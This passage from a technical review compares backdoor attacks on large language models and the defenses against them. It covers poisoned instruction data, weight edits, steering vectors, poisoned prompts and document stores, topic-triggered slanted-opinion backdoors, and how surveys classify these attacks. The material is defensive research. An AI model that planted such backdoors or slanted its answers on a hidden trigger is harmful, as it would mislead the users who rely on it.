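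*ConfGuard* tested CleanGen as a detector, counting a large change in the meaning of the answer as an alarm. CleanGen caught 71% to 94% of attacks on average, but false alarms ranged from 2% to 54% depending on the dataset. *ConfGuard* suggests that the reference model's size and training data differed too much from the suspect model's, so the two gave different answers even to harmless questions. CleanGen also made responses take 2.4 times as long. Its designers meant it to correct answers rather than detect attacks, so these figures may understate its value.

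In **Chain-of-Scrutiny**, a method from 2024, the defender asks the model to explain its answer step by step and then checks whether the steps support the conclusion. If a trigger forces the answer "positive", the model may still give reasons for "negative". The method suits customers who can only send queries, and the main tests supporting it used questions with a definite answer. The check is much weaker when the backdoor affects the reasoning too. A false step like the one BadChain plants can lead logically to a wrong answer, and an argument for a slanted opinion can be consistent. Cheng and colleagues describe the reverse case, an attack on AI agents that alters only the intermediate steps, so the final answer could be correct even though the agent did something harmful on the way.

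### When the target is a slanted opinion

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) tests defenses against a backdoor whose target output has no fixed wording. The attacker trains a model to generate favorable or unfavorable text about a chosen topic, then publishes the model for download. Because this attacker controls the training, the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data ranged from 5% to 100%. Attaching the slanted text to a normal answer in some runs had no consistent effect.

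They ran more than 1,000 evaluations, mainly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, on three topics: abortion, OpenAI and Joe Biden. They compared five attacks. CBA and EmbedX respond to particular words. The other three respond to the topic itself:

- VPI trains the model on slanted answers written by GPT-4.
- SFT trains it on slanted answers derived from the original Llama model.
- DPO trains it to prefer those answers to the normal ones.

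Another model, GPT-5-nano, scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1. The original Llama model's answers averaged 0.13. Negative slants were much easier to produce than positive ones. VPI raised the average to between 0.37 and 0.48, while no positive attack lowered it below 0.10. Das and colleagues found that the negative training answers were more probable under the original model, which may have made them easier to learn. The scale also limits the positive attacks, because an average that starts at 0.13 can fall by at most 0.13.

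They then applied two defenses, CROW and CleanGen. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal state changes more consistently from layer to layer, on the theory that triggers disturb these changes. CleanGen used the original Llama model as its reference. The table shows negativity scores for the attacks meant to make the model hostile to OpenAI, when all the fine-tuning data was poisoned and no normal answers were attached.

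| Attack | No defense | CROW | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| EmbedX | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| VPI | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| SFT | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

CROW removed the slant that SFT had produced but slightly worsened the slant from VPI. The two attacks had the same target behavior, trigger topic and base model, so neither the goal nor the trigger explains the difference. The source of the training answers might explain it, since Das and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's better writing made VPI more effective.

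CROW also did a lot of damage to the models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the original model scored 0.46, and guessing would score about 0.25. After CROW, the models with negative slants averaged between 0.29 and 0.40, depending on the attack. Against positive slants, CROW sometimes overcorrected. In one DPO model, the negativity score rose from 0.15 to 0.36, so a defender trying to remove flattery would have ended up with a hostile model.

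CleanGen brought the score under every attack in the table close to the original, and MMLU scores stayed between 0.44 and 0.48 across the experiments. It required running two models at once. But the conditions were about as favorable as possible, because the reference was the very model the attacker had started from. A defender who has that model could use it instead. Defenders usually keep the fine-tuned version because it has learned something useful. Das and colleagues left such skills for future work, so their results don't show whether CleanGen would overwrite a new skill along with the slant.

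The scores need some caution because GPT-5-nano was instructed to rate how negative the text was, without being told the topic or asked whether the answer was fair. A politely worded but one-sided answer could therefore get a low score. Das and colleagues recommend checking the scores against human judgments.

### Choosing a defense when the goal is unknown

A defender knows what the system is for and which failures would be serious, but rarely knows what an attacker wants. A bank can plan for leaked account details, and a software company can plan for insecure code, even without evidence of an attack.

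This works best when the list of bad behaviors is short. Developers largely agree on what a chat model should refuse, so one set of examples for BEEAR can cover attackers with different purposes. Slanted opinions are harder to cover, because an attacker could choose any person, product or policy as the subject. A defender who prepared examples about three politicians would have no reason to expect them to work against slanted opinions about a fourth.

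Asking what each defense requires of the target behavior is more practical than guessing the attacker's motive. A company whose assistant runs commands might choose ConfGuard, since a malicious command often has to match word for word to work. The company would still need another defense against harmful code that varies between requests. A news service would get little from ConfGuard and might do better with CleanGen, if it can find a suitable reference model.

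Customers without access to probabilities or a reference model can still test for slant on the topics they care about, for example by asking the same questions about several rival companies and comparing the answers. A difference in tone wouldn't prove there is a backdoor, because models also pick up opinions from ordinary training data, but it would still be a reason not to rely on the model for that topic.

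## Why do surveys put the same attack in different classes?

Surveys often put the same attack in different classes, even when they describe it in much the same way. This matters to a defender who looks up an attack by name, because the attack's class would ideally suggest where to look for the backdoor and which defenses to try.

### Ten attacks in four surveys

*A Survey of Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of their survey of fine-tuning methods, classifies all ten attacks in the table below. Zhou and colleagues, who divide the pipeline into three stages, also classify all ten. Liu and colleagues, who separate training time from inference time, leave out TrojLLM, and Cheng and colleagues leave out PoisonedRAG. In the last column, ALLM means an attack on a large language model, and APMP means an attack that involves PEFT.

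| Attack | What the attacker does | Zhao and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | Poisons instruction-tuning data so that the model acts as if its prompt held an extra instruction | PEFT | Fine-tuning | Training time | ALLM |
| *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu and colleagues) | Poisons the instructions in a training set | PEFT | Fine-tuning | Training time | ALLM |
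| Malicious adapters (Dong and colleagues) | Hides a backdoor in a LoRA adapter | PEFT | Fine-tuning | Training time | APMP |
| BadEdit | Edits a few weights directly | Full-parameter | Pre-training | Inference time | ALLM |
| TA2 | Adds vectors to the model's activations | No fine-tuning | Pre-training | Inference time | ALLM |
| TrojLLM | Searches for a trigger and a poisoned prompt by querying the model | PEFT | Inference | Not listed | ALLM |
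| ICLAttack | Poisons the demonstrations in a prompt | No fine-tuning | Inference | Inference time | ALLM |
| BadChain | Puts a false reasoning step in the demonstrations | No fine-tuning | Inference | Training time | ALLM |
| PoisonedRAG | Plants text in a document store | Full-parameter | Inference | Inference time | Not listed |
| In-context attack (Kandpal and colleagues) | Fine-tunes a model so that a trigger works during in-context learning | Full-parameter | Inference | Inference time | ALLM |

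In the first three surveys, the labels "fine-tuning" and "training time" suggest that the attacker changed the model's weights, while "inference" and "no fine-tuning" suggest that the weights stayed the same. On this reading, the three surveys agree on only four of the ten attacks: VPI, *Instructions as Backdoors*, the malicious adapters and ICLAttack.

The surveys also mislead readers about different attacks. Zhao and colleagues' labels are wrong about the weights for TrojLLM and PoisonedRAG. Zhou and colleagues' labels are wrong for TA2 and the attack by Kandpal and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues' labels are wrong for BadEdit, BadChain and the attack by Kandpal and colleagues. A majority vote wouldn't help much. It would be right about eight attacks, the same number as Zhao and colleagues alone, with a tie for TrojLLM and the wrong answer for the attack by Kandpal and colleagues.

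Cheng and colleagues put eight of their nine attacks in ALLM. These eight include attacks on weights, activations and prompts, so a defender can't tell from the class which of these an attack targets.

### BadEdit in four classes

*BadEdit* (2024) treats planting a backdoor as editing what a model knows. The attacker starts with a clean model and changes a small fraction of its weights, using only a few poisoned samples and no retraining in the usual sense. Zhou and colleagues list the attack's targets as GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Cheng and colleagues list an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.6% and a clean accuracy of 90.5%.

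The four surveys don't dispute these facts, but each puts the attack in a different place.

BadEdit changes a few of the model's original weights. Zhao and colleagues have no class for such attacks, so it fits neither full-parameter fine-tuning nor PEFT. Full-parameter fine-tuning is arguably closer, because the backdoor ends up in the model's own weights and there is no adapter to delete. But a defender who saw that label would expect changes throughout the model, while a comparison with a trusted copy's weights would show changes in only a small part of it.

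Zhou and colleagues name model editing and data poisoning as the two common approaches in the pre-training phase. But anyone who can overwrite the weights can use BadEdit, a model-editing attack, at any time after pre-training. A company that checked its model only when pre-training ended would miss a later edit.

Liu and colleagues define inference-time attacks as training-free methods that exploit clean models. BadEdit fits that definition because the attacker starts with a clean model and edits its weights without ordinary training. But the other attacks in the class mostly work through documents and demonstrations, so a defender might check those and not the weights.

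**Attacks on large language models.** This label is correct, but it would also be correct for any other attack on GPT-J.

The surveys agree more on subheadings than on classes. Zhou and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues all discuss BadEdit under the subheading "model editing", and disagree only about which class it belongs to. They also agree on the subheadings for VPI and *Instructions as Backdoors* (instruction tuning), TA2 (model editing), and ICLAttack and the attack by Kandpal and colleagues (in-context learning). A defender will often learn more from the subheading than from the class above it, though a shared subheading can still be misleading, as it is for TA2.

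### One word with several meanings

Zhou and colleagues say their model editing subsection covers only methods that modify weights, but they include TA2, which uses steering vectors to push the model's answers in a harmful direction without changing the stored weights. Liu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues also list TA2 under model editing. They seem to use the term for any change inside the model, whether to its weights or its activations.

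Comparing a model's weights with the published version would reveal BadEdit, but it could miss TA2 if the steering vectors were in the software that runs the model.

"Prompt" is just as ambiguous, because it can mean a soft prompt, which is a form of PEFT, or a hard prompt, which consists of ordinary tokens. TrojLLM searches for text by sending queries to a model it can't otherwise access, so it trains no parameters. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless put it under PEFT, probably because it optimizes a prompt. Zhou and colleagues put it under inference, and Cheng and colleagues list it with attacks on models that customers reach through an API. An operator can check a hard prompt for odd phrases, but not a soft prompt.

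The term "user input" causes a similar problem with *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, an attack in which ordinary users' prompts carry the poison. Zhou and colleagues list the attack under inference, when users normally send prompts, although their own description mentions the training process. Cheng and colleagues list it under reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the poisoned prompts end up in that stage of training. A defender who followed Zhou and colleagues' label would filter queries as they arrived, but it is more important to check user prompts later, when the developer selects them for training.

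The surveys disagree about the attack by Kandpal and colleagues because they use "stage" to mean different things. Zhao and colleagues classify it by when the model is trained, and two of the other surveys classify it by when the backdoor is activated. Liu and colleagues contradict their own definition of inference-time attacks. They say such attacks don't need a model that already has a backdoor, but describe this attack as using one.

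### One label for an attack with several properties

VPI and *Instructions as Backdoors* both poison instruction-tuning data, which a developer can use to train every weight or only an adapter. Zhao and colleagues classify both attacks under PEFT, although neither attack determines which of these the developer trains.

A defender who saw virtual prompt injection (VPI) mistakenly listed under parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) might scan downloaded adapters and assume a fully tuned model is safe. Screening the instruction data would be more useful, whichever training method the developer used.

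Surveys can classify the composite backdoor attack (CBA) by even more properties. The attacker scatters several trigger parts across the instruction and the input, and the backdoor activates only when all the parts are present. The attacker plants the backdoor with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory. The attack works on language models and on models that also accept images.

Zhou and colleagues put CBA under PEFT, within the fine-tuning phase, in their text, but under pre-training in their summary table. Cheng and colleagues list it with multimodal attacks, although Zhou and colleagues record tests on five text-only models. A reader who finds CBA under the multimodal heading might not realize that it also threatens text-only assistants.

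One solution is to list an attack in more than one class. Zhou and colleagues do this with W2SAttack, which transfers a backdoor from a small model to a larger one through knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. They discuss it with distillation attacks under pre-training and again with PEFT attacks under fine-tuning, and they explain why. This breaks the rule that each attack should fit only one class, but it tells the reader more than choosing one class would.

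Surveys sometimes classify an attack by a property that has nothing to do with the class. Zhou and colleagues group attacks that use GPT to write poisoned samples under pre-training. The group includes CODEBREAKER because that attack uses GPT-4 to disguise malicious code. But CODEBREAKER targets a code-completion model that someone fine-tunes on the poisoned data, so the summary table puts it under fine-tuning. An attacker could use GPT-4 to write poisoned samples for any stage, so a defender can't determine which dataset to check from the writing tool alone.

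### Classes from the BERT era

Many of the classes make more sense if you know how people used BERT and similar models. They usually downloaded a general-purpose model and fine-tuned it for one task, such as sorting film reviews.

Zhou and colleagues probably put BadEdit under pre-training because they seem to use the term for anything an attacker does to a model before the victim starts work on it. In the same subsection, they discuss earlier attacks on BERT-style models, such as NOTABLE, in which the attacker poisons a pre-trained model that the victim then downloads and fine-tunes. They also count fine-tuning a pre-trained model on poisoned data as a way of editing its weights.

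That use of the word made sense when nearly every victim fine-tuned the model. It is less helpful for chat models, which go through more training before release and are often used as downloaded.

Cheng and colleagues kept the older classes and added a new one for large models. Their comparison of representative attacks includes 23 in the three older classes, and all 23 target BERT-style or earlier models. They put instruction-tuning attacks in the new class, although attacks such as VPI can also fit AFMT, the older class for final models that the victim uses unchanged. Cheng and colleagues themselves compare instruction-tuning attacks with AFMT and note that both are a serious threat when the attacker has full access.

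Model size doesn't always decide the class. Dong and colleagues' malicious adapters are add-ons for large language models, so they could have gone into ALLM. Cheng and colleagues put them in APMP with attacks on BERT-style models because both involve parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT). This choice is more useful to a defender, who can scan an adapter as a separate file.

### Surveys with different purposes

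Surveys can put the same attack in different classes without any of them being wrong. All four surveys describe VPI accurately enough to identify it, but they classify it by different criteria.

- Zhao and colleagues are interested in the attacker's costs, so they ask how much of the model someone has to train.
- Zhou and colleagues follow the order in which developers build a model, so they ask at which step the poisoned data enters.
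- Liu and colleagues, whose survey grew partly out of a conference tutorial, focus on threats from newer development methods such as instruction tuning.
- Cheng and colleagues want to show the variety of ways to attack large models, so they treat instruction tuning as one of ten attack surfaces.

Any of these classifications could help a researcher decide what to study next. But a company that bought instruction data from a contractor needs to know who could have altered the data and whether anyone has checked it. It can work out part of the answer from the labels "fine-tuning" and "instruction tuning", but almost none from "PEFT" or "ALLM".

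A survey's purpose may also lead it to group attacks that a defender would want to separate. ICLAttack and TA2 both need little computation because neither requires fine-tuning, so a survey that compares attacks by computing requirements may put them together. But a defender would look for ICLAttack in the prompt and TA2 in the running model.

### Classes for whatever is left over

Every survey has to decide where to put attacks that don't fit its classes. Under supervised fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues have a heading called "Others", including attacks that work through model merging and knowledge distillation and one that manipulates how uncertain the model appears.

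ATBA is a distillation attack that passes a backdoor from a small teacher model to a larger student. Liu and colleagues put it in "Others", Zhou and colleagues put it under pre-training, and Cheng and colleagues, several of whom also created ATBA, list it in ALLM as a "transferable attack". The three surveys agree on what the attack does, but none has a main class for backdoors that arrive through another model. A defender would want such a class because these attacks call for different advice, which is to check the teacher before training the student.

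An attack on the tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model reads, is harder to classify. An attacker who alters the tokenizer can change the units the model receives without touching the user's text or the trained weights. Cheng and colleagues describe this attack as "training-free" but put it in AFMT, a class for attacks that involve training. Zhou and colleagues put it under inference, in a subsection mostly about poisoned document stores.

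A defender following either label could easily miss the attack. It doesn't change the text, so inspecting samples can't detect it, as Cheng and colleagues point out. Comparing the tokenizer file with the official version would be a better check, but neither label would lead a defender to think of it.

### Plain errors

In BadChain, the attacker puts a false reasoning step in the demonstrations in the prompt. Liu and colleagues list the attack under instruction tuning and say that the attacker inserts the step during training. Zhou and colleagues note that BadChain's targets include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which the attacker could reach only through an API. Liu and colleagues' classification is therefore wrong under any definition of "training time", and a defender who relied on it would search a training set that the attacker had not changed.

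Zhao and colleagues probably made a similar error when they put PoisonedRAG under full-parameter fine-tuning. The attack plants text in a document store and changes none of the model's parameters. ELBA-Bench counts it among the attacks without fine-tuning.

Zhou and colleagues sometimes disagree with themselves. Their preprint's summary table covers 31 attacks, and four of them are in a different phase from the one in the text:

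| Attack | Phase in the text | Phase in the table |
|---|---|---|
| CBA | Fine-tuning | Pre-training |
| CODEBREAKER | Pre-training | Fine-tuning |
| SynGhost | Fine-tuning | Pre-training |
| ALANCA | Fine-tuning | Pre-training |

The table's classification of SynGhost, an attack with syntactic triggers, is the better one. Cheng and several of his co-authors created SynGhost, and their survey lists it among attacks on pre-trained models that the victim later fine-tunes. Neither phase seems right for ALANCA. Zhou and colleagues describe it as a way to find inputs that fool a code model with a limited number of queries, which doesn't require changing the model.

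The surveys also contain smaller citation errors. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the reference for VPI prints as a question mark, although the paper is in their bibliography. Cheng and colleagues cite TA2 with the number for MEGen, another model-editing attack. A reader who followed that number would find a paper about changing a model's weights and might conclude that TA2 changes them too.

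A reader can tell an error from a difference of opinion by comparing a survey's label with the survey's own definition of the class, and then with the original paper's account of the attack. Liu and colleagues' label for BadEdit passes the first check because the attack fits their unusual definition of inference time. They describe a different attack from the one in the BadChain paper, so their label for BadChain fails the second check.

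### Is a poisoned prompt a backdoor?

Surveys classify the same attack differently partly because researchers disagree about whether an attack that leaves the model unchanged can be a backdoor. In BadChain, ICLAttack and PoisonedRAG, the attacker changes only text that the model reads.

The argument for calling an attack a backdoor even if it leaves the model's weights unchanged starts from the model's behavior. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks and defenses, describes backdoor attacks as using crafted triggers in the input to make a model produce the output an attacker has specified, and doesn't mention changed weights. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* lists the benchmark's attacks as data poisoning, weight poisoning, hidden-state steering and chain-of-thought attacks. Steering, the method TA2 uses, doesn't change the weights,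 and an attacker can carry out a chain-of-thought attack such as BadChain entirely in the prompt.

Customized assistants are a concrete example. Someone can write instructions for a commercial model, add a hidden rule that applies only when a trigger appears, and offer the result to other people. Cheng and colleagues list an attack of this kind with an attack success rate of 99.6% and a clean accuracy of 92.8%. Zhou and colleagues describe similar attacks, without retraining, on closed models including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The person using the assistant sees normal answers until the trigger appears, just as they would if the backdoor were in the weights. They usually can't see the instructions or the weights, so it matters little to them which one contains the backdoor.

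An attacker can also separate injection from activation without any training. Anydoor, which targets models that accept images, adds a disturbance to the image and uses text to set off the harmful behavior. Cheng and colleagues emphasize that the attacker can set up the attack at one time and activate it at another. An ordinary backdoor has the same two stages.

A poisoned prompt does not give the model a backdoor under the definitions in *ConfGuard* and the formula of Cheng and colleagues. Both tie a backdoor to training, which changes the model's parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta_P$, and a poisoned prompt leaves them at $\theta$.

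The narrower definition is useful in practice because using one name for both backdoored weights and poisoned prompts could lead a defender to choose the wrong tool. A backdoor in the weights is copied along with the model, and the victim may have no clean version to restore. A poisoned prompt affects only the systems that use it, and the operator can remove it by deleting the text.

A loose definition can also cover attacks that have little to do with backdoors. Liu and colleagues include many-shot jailbreaking, in which about 128 demonstrations in a prompt lead a model into harmful behavior without a separate trigger.

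Zhou and colleagues go further by listing GCG under pre-training. GCG searches for a string of tokens that makes a safety-trained model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The string looks a little like a trigger, but no one planted a link between it and the behavior. GCG exploits a weakness the model already had, so a fresh copy from the official source would have it too. Screening the pre-training data for poison wouldn't help either, because there may not be any.

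Zhou and colleagues seem to include GCG because it uses gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would affect the output, and some backdoor attacks use similar methods to choose a trigger. They group these methods together and note that attackers could use them in any phase. The same group includes GCQ, a version of GCG that queries a remote model, and GBRT, which searches for prompts that expose unsafe behavior. All three methods find inputs without planting a backdoor.

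The surveys haven't settled the dispute, and some are themselves inconsistent. Liu and colleagues define backdoor attacks as contaminating training data. Zhou and colleagues classify them in general as "training-time white-box integrity attacks", where "white-box" means that the attacker has access to the model's internals. Cheng and colleagues use the formula with $\theta_P$. Yet all three include attacks that change neither the training data nor the weights. Only Zhao and colleagues account for such attacks from the start, with a class for attacks without fine-tuning.

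The wider definition doesn't have to cover every jailbreak, because it still requires something planted in advance and a trigger that activates it. ICLAttack and BadChain can meet both conditions. GCG doesn't, because nothing is planted in advance, and neither does many-shot jailbreaking, because it has no trigger.

PoisonedRAG is harder to classify. The attacker plants text in advance that affects the answer to a particular question. If the question counts as a trigger, the attack is a backdoor. But then any false document in the store would be a backdoor for every question where it contributed to a wrong answer, which makes the term very broad. The attack on document search that is triggered by grammatical errors is more clearly a backdoor, because the errors are separate from what the user wants to know.

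It is unclear for a different reason whether TA2 is a backdoor under these conditions. Zhou and colleagues list no trigger type for it. If its vectors push every answer in a harmful direction, it has no trigger and isn't a backdoor. But the blank entry doesn't prove that TA2 has no trigger, because they also list no trigger type for an attack hidden in a model's architecture, and they say elsewhere that this attack detects trigger tokens.

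The definition also affects where a defender will find advice. NIST lists its countermeasures for tampered documents under indirect prompt injection, so someone responsible for a document store who read only about backdoors would miss them.

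## Do classifications with several dimensions do better?

Surveys often disagree because they give one label to an attack that has several properties. Cheng and colleagues, for example, combine the attacker's capability and the affected stage in one list of four classes, so readers have to work out which of the two a label refers to. A survey can avoid this by recording each property in its own column. Two surveys that disagree about one column can then still agree about the others.

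### Four choices and six measurements

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) records 34 traits for each of 65 papers. It covers only attacks that tamper with a model's training, which rules out poisoned prompts such as BadChain. Some of the poisoning it covers needs no trigger, so its subject is not quite the same as backdoors.

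Their scheme describes the attacker's choices with four "specifications". In the first three, a choice is "concrete" if it involves fixed text and "meta" if it involves a concept.

- **Poison set:** the examples the attacker selects. Choosing every text that contains a certain name is concrete, and choosing every text about politics is meta.
- **Trigger function:** the change the attacker makes to those examples. Inserting "cf" is concrete, and rewriting the sentence structure is meta.
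- **Poison behavior:** the target behavior. A particular label is concrete, and an insult in any wording is meta.
- **Deployment:** whether the attacker hands over poisoned data or a poisoned model, and whether they use an "identity trigger", which means leaving the input as it is.

In symbols, the attacker replaces an input $x$ and its answer $y$ with

$$\mathcal{P}(x, y) = (\mathcal{T}(x),\, \mathcal{L}(y))$$

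where $\mathcal{T}$ is the trigger function and $\mathcal{L}$ changes the answer. With an identity trigger, $\mathcal{T}(x) = x$.

The scheme also has six metrics. Two are attack success rate (ASR) and clean performance, which extends clean accuracy to tasks other than classification. Efficiency relates these results to the share of the data the attacker poisons. Persistence is the ASR that remains after further training, a defense or a change of task. The "clean label" metric is whether a person would agree with the labels on the poisoned examples. Stealthiness is how well the poisoned text or model avoids detection. Fendley and colleagues elsewhere count seven metrics because they treat text and model stealthiness separately.

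They discuss the papers under four themes: concepts, persistence, stealthiness and unique tasks, such as generating code or images. They split persistence and stealthiness into three parts each, making eight categories. The category counts add up to 213, so the average paper belongs to more than three categories.

### One attack in four columns

The four surveys in the previous section each give virtual prompt injection (VPI) one label: PEFT, fine-tuning, training time or attacks on large language models. None of these labels describes what the attack makes the model do. Fendley and colleagues describe the target behavior as a concept. For example, the model answers as if someone had told it to describe Joe Biden negatively. The rest of VPI's profile follows from how the attack works. The table compares VPI with Kurita and colleagues' attack on film reviews.

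| Column | "cf" in film reviews | VPI |
|---|---|---|
| Poison set | Negative reviews | Requests about a chosen topic |
| Trigger function | Insert "cf" | Identity: nothing added |
| Poison behavior | The label "positive" | An unfavorable answer in any wording |
| Deployment | Poisoned model | Poisoned data |

The most useful of VPI's old labels was the subheading "instruction tuning", from which a developer can at least learn which dataset to check. With the profile, they can also judge what kind of check might work. The attacker adds no odd word to the request, so ONION has nothing to delete. The answers have no fixed wording, so ConfGuard, which looks for memorized sentences, would probably miss them.

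Someone who reads only the trigger column might still conclude that VPI has no trigger. In this report's terms, VPI's trigger is the topic of the request. Fendley and colleagues record the topic under "poison set" because the attacker selects requests about it without changing them.

### Do the extra columns predict which defenses work?

Some do. Fendley and colleagues report that translating a text into another language and back doesn't stop attacks with an identity trigger. This makes sense, since the attacker has added nothing for the translation to remove. They also found that many defenses do badly against clean-label attacks, because these defenses look for examples whose labels don't match their content. DeBITE, which removes words strongly correlated with a label, does work against such attacks.

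Clean labels also make the attack harder. In one cited experiment, an attacker using wrong labels reached an attack success rate of 90% by poisoning 0.145% of the data, but needed to poison 1.5% with clean labels. A classification by trigger form would miss this difference, because the attacker can use the same trigger either way.

Fendley and colleagues report that CUBE, a defense that looks for unusual clusters in a model's internal states, works well against style triggers and has little effect on clean-label attacks. But the style attack they cite for the first finding was also a clean-label attack, according to the paper's title. Neither the trigger type nor the clean-label category alone predicts how well CUBE works, and two papers are too few to show whether the combination would.

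A column can also record the wrong quantity. The efficiency column gives the poisoned share of the data, but Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned examples matters far more. A developer can learn little from an entry of "0.1%" without knowing the size of the dataset.

### Associative, passive and active backdoors

Some surveys have looked for a better single axis instead. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning*, sort attacks by what happens to the model's reasoning. Two of the team, Shuai Zhao and Anh Tuan Luu, also worked on the survey of fine-tuning methods. Hu and colleagues published the new survey in *Findings of ACL* in July 2026. It has three classes:

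- In an **associative** attack, the trigger leads straight to the malicious output and the model skips its usual reasoning. VPI is in this class, as is Breaking of Thought (BoT), which makes a reasoning model answer without thinking first.
- In a **passive** attack, the attacker plants a malicious rule or instruction and the model follows it. One example, BadReasoner, makes the model reason at great length.
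- In an **active** attack, the attacker supplies poisoned examples and the model generalizes a false pattern from them. BadChain and ICLAttack are in this class.

This axis draws attention to harm that a check of final answers would miss. BadReasoner can make a model waste a lot of computation and still give the correct answer. Hu and colleagues point out that an ASR counting only wrong answers would then be near zero, even though the attack had worked. An operator who pays for each token could detect this by logging the length of the model's reasoning.

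To see whether the axis is new, it helps to compare it with the older division by fine-tuning method. Hu and colleagues list a training strategy for each of 26 attacks. Counting them gives these totals:

| Class | Attacks that train the model | Attacks that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | 4 | 2 |
| Passive | 7 | 3 |
| Active | 0 | 10 |

The associative and passive classes each include attacks from more than one class in the old division, so they add information. The active class falls entirely within the class that Zhao and colleagues call "no fine-tuning", almost by definition, because an active attack works through examples in the model's context. The distinction between passive and active also resembles an older one by Yang and colleagues, between triggers carried by instructions and triggers carried by demonstrations. The new part of the axis is whether the model skips its reasoning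 or follows a corrupted version of it.

Some attacks could go in more than one class. Hu and colleagues call VPI associative, but it also fits their definition of passive, because the model behaves as if it had received a hidden instruction. They call DarkMind passive, although they say the attacker plants it with in-context examples, which fits their definition of active. Their active class also includes SLEEK, which isn't a backdoor in the sense used here because it doesn't plant a trigger. It uses carefully designed prompts to extract knowledge that developers had tried to erase from a model.

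### Which defenses go with these classes?

Hu and colleagues sort 15 defenses by mechanism rather than matching them to the paper's three classes. Four work during training, two adjust or probe the model's output, three use in-context learning, and six check the model's reasoning.

Their discussion does link a few attacks to defenses. They suggest that auditing instructions would weaken attacks that hijack the model's instructions, and that inspecting demonstrations closely would limit attacks such as BadChain. Both suggestions depend on the carrier, so a defender could have reached them from the older classification.

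They also argue that associative attacks evade defenses that analyze reasoning, because the model produces no reasoning to analyze. This is plausible for BoT but less convincing for an attack that flips a label, because a defender can ask for an explanation, as in Chain-of-Scrutiny, and may see that the explanation doesn't support the answer. That method has more trouble with the coherent but false arguments typical of passive and active attacks. The new axis may therefore help defenders choose a reasoning check, but in nearly the opposite way to the one Hu and colleagues suggest.

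The access column can also mislead a defender. It lists 10 of the 15 defenses as "black-box", which normally means that the defender can only send inputs and read outputs. But one of the 10, UniGuardian, needs the scores that the model gives to possible next words, so a customer who sees only text couldn't use it.

### Other surveys from 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys haven't settled on one approach. *Backdoor threats in large language models* (2025), published in *Science China Information Sciences*, lists "LLM life cycle" among its keywords, which suggests that it sorts attacks and defenses by pipeline stage. It also compares backdoors in language models with those in older kinds of neural network.

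*A survey of backdoor attacks and defences* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) similarly compares attacks and defenses by type of model, covering neural networks in general and then language models. As with the separate class that Cheng and colleagues made for large models, a defender learns little from this about where a backdoor is. But the wider scope is useful because the survey's references include attacks on the memory of the hardware that runs a neural network, which a defender who checked only weights, prompts and document stores would overlook.

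*Toward secure AI*, a 2026 survey by Ahmad, Shah and colleagues, uses three dimensions: the attack vector, the trigger mechanism and the component the attacker targets. These are close to what a defender would ask, which is how the backdoor got in, what sets it off and where it is. The survey covers language, images, graphs and generative AI, and the researchers found that measures specific to each field make comparison difficult. They didn't test any defenses, so they can't show whether the three dimensions lead to better choices.

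### Several labels for one method

A survey can also keep its classes and let each method belong to several. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety rules. The review, later extended to May 2026, covers 272 studies. It gives each method every label that applies, because choosing only the dominant one would hide combinations.

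They sort defenses first by whether each one detects an attack or reduces its effects, and then by where it does so. Detection methods examine the input, the output or the model's internal state. Methods that reduce an attack's effects process the input, train the model, intervene in the model or process the output. A defender can infer from these labels roughly what access a method needs, which is often not possible with the mechanisms in *Rethinking Reasoning*.

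Hong and colleagues review a defense in which a model reconstructs the user's prompt from the answer it gave. They list it under both input processing and output processing. If they listed it under only one, an operator who can check answers but not alter prompts might miss it or not notice that it needs both kinds of processing.

They also show why a label should describe a particular version of a defense, since versions with the same name can need different labels. Their software includes a "perplexity filter" that scores the model's answers and needs access to the model. The paper this filter comes from describes one that scores incoming prompts with a separate model.

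Extra labels don't correct a mistake higher up in the scheme. Hong and colleagues list backdoors under white-box attacks, which they define as attacks that exploit direct access to the model's internals, but their example is a backdoor planted by poisoning human feedback. An attacker can do that by tampering with the data alone, so a developer who kept the weights secret would still be at risk.

### The cost of more dimensions

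Each new dimension multiplies the number of possible combinations. Fendley and colleagues distinguish two kinds of poison set, three kinds of trigger (concrete, meta and identity), two kinds of behavior and two kinds of deployment, which makes 24 combinations. If their 65 papers were spread evenly, each combination would have fewer than three. Adding a yes-or-no entry for each of the six metrics would make 1,536 combinations, at least 1,471 of them empty.

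Comparisons between such small groups are unreliable. Hong and colleagues tested 20 attacks, and jailbreaks that used another language model to search for prompts seemed to have an advantage on models whose internals were available. The advantage reversed when they left out one method, GPTFUZZER. A survey that split 20 attacks into 24 groups would have even fewer attacks per group to compare.

An empty combination can still be informative if the reader knows why it is empty. Hong and colleagues had 11 models, 21 attack settings and 10 defense settings, which would make 2,310 combinations, but they could run only 1,662 because some methods need access that certain models don't provide. A defender can ignore the other 648 because they are impossible.

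Other combinations are empty because nobody has tried them. Fendley and colleagues recorded whether attackers insert, replace or delete text, and found almost no work on deletion. They recommend studying deletion because developers already remove harmful or unhelpful examples from their datasets, and an attacker could do damage in much the same way. Most data screening would help little because it looks for suspicious examples, and here the important ones are missing. A list of known attack types would probably not have revealed this gap.

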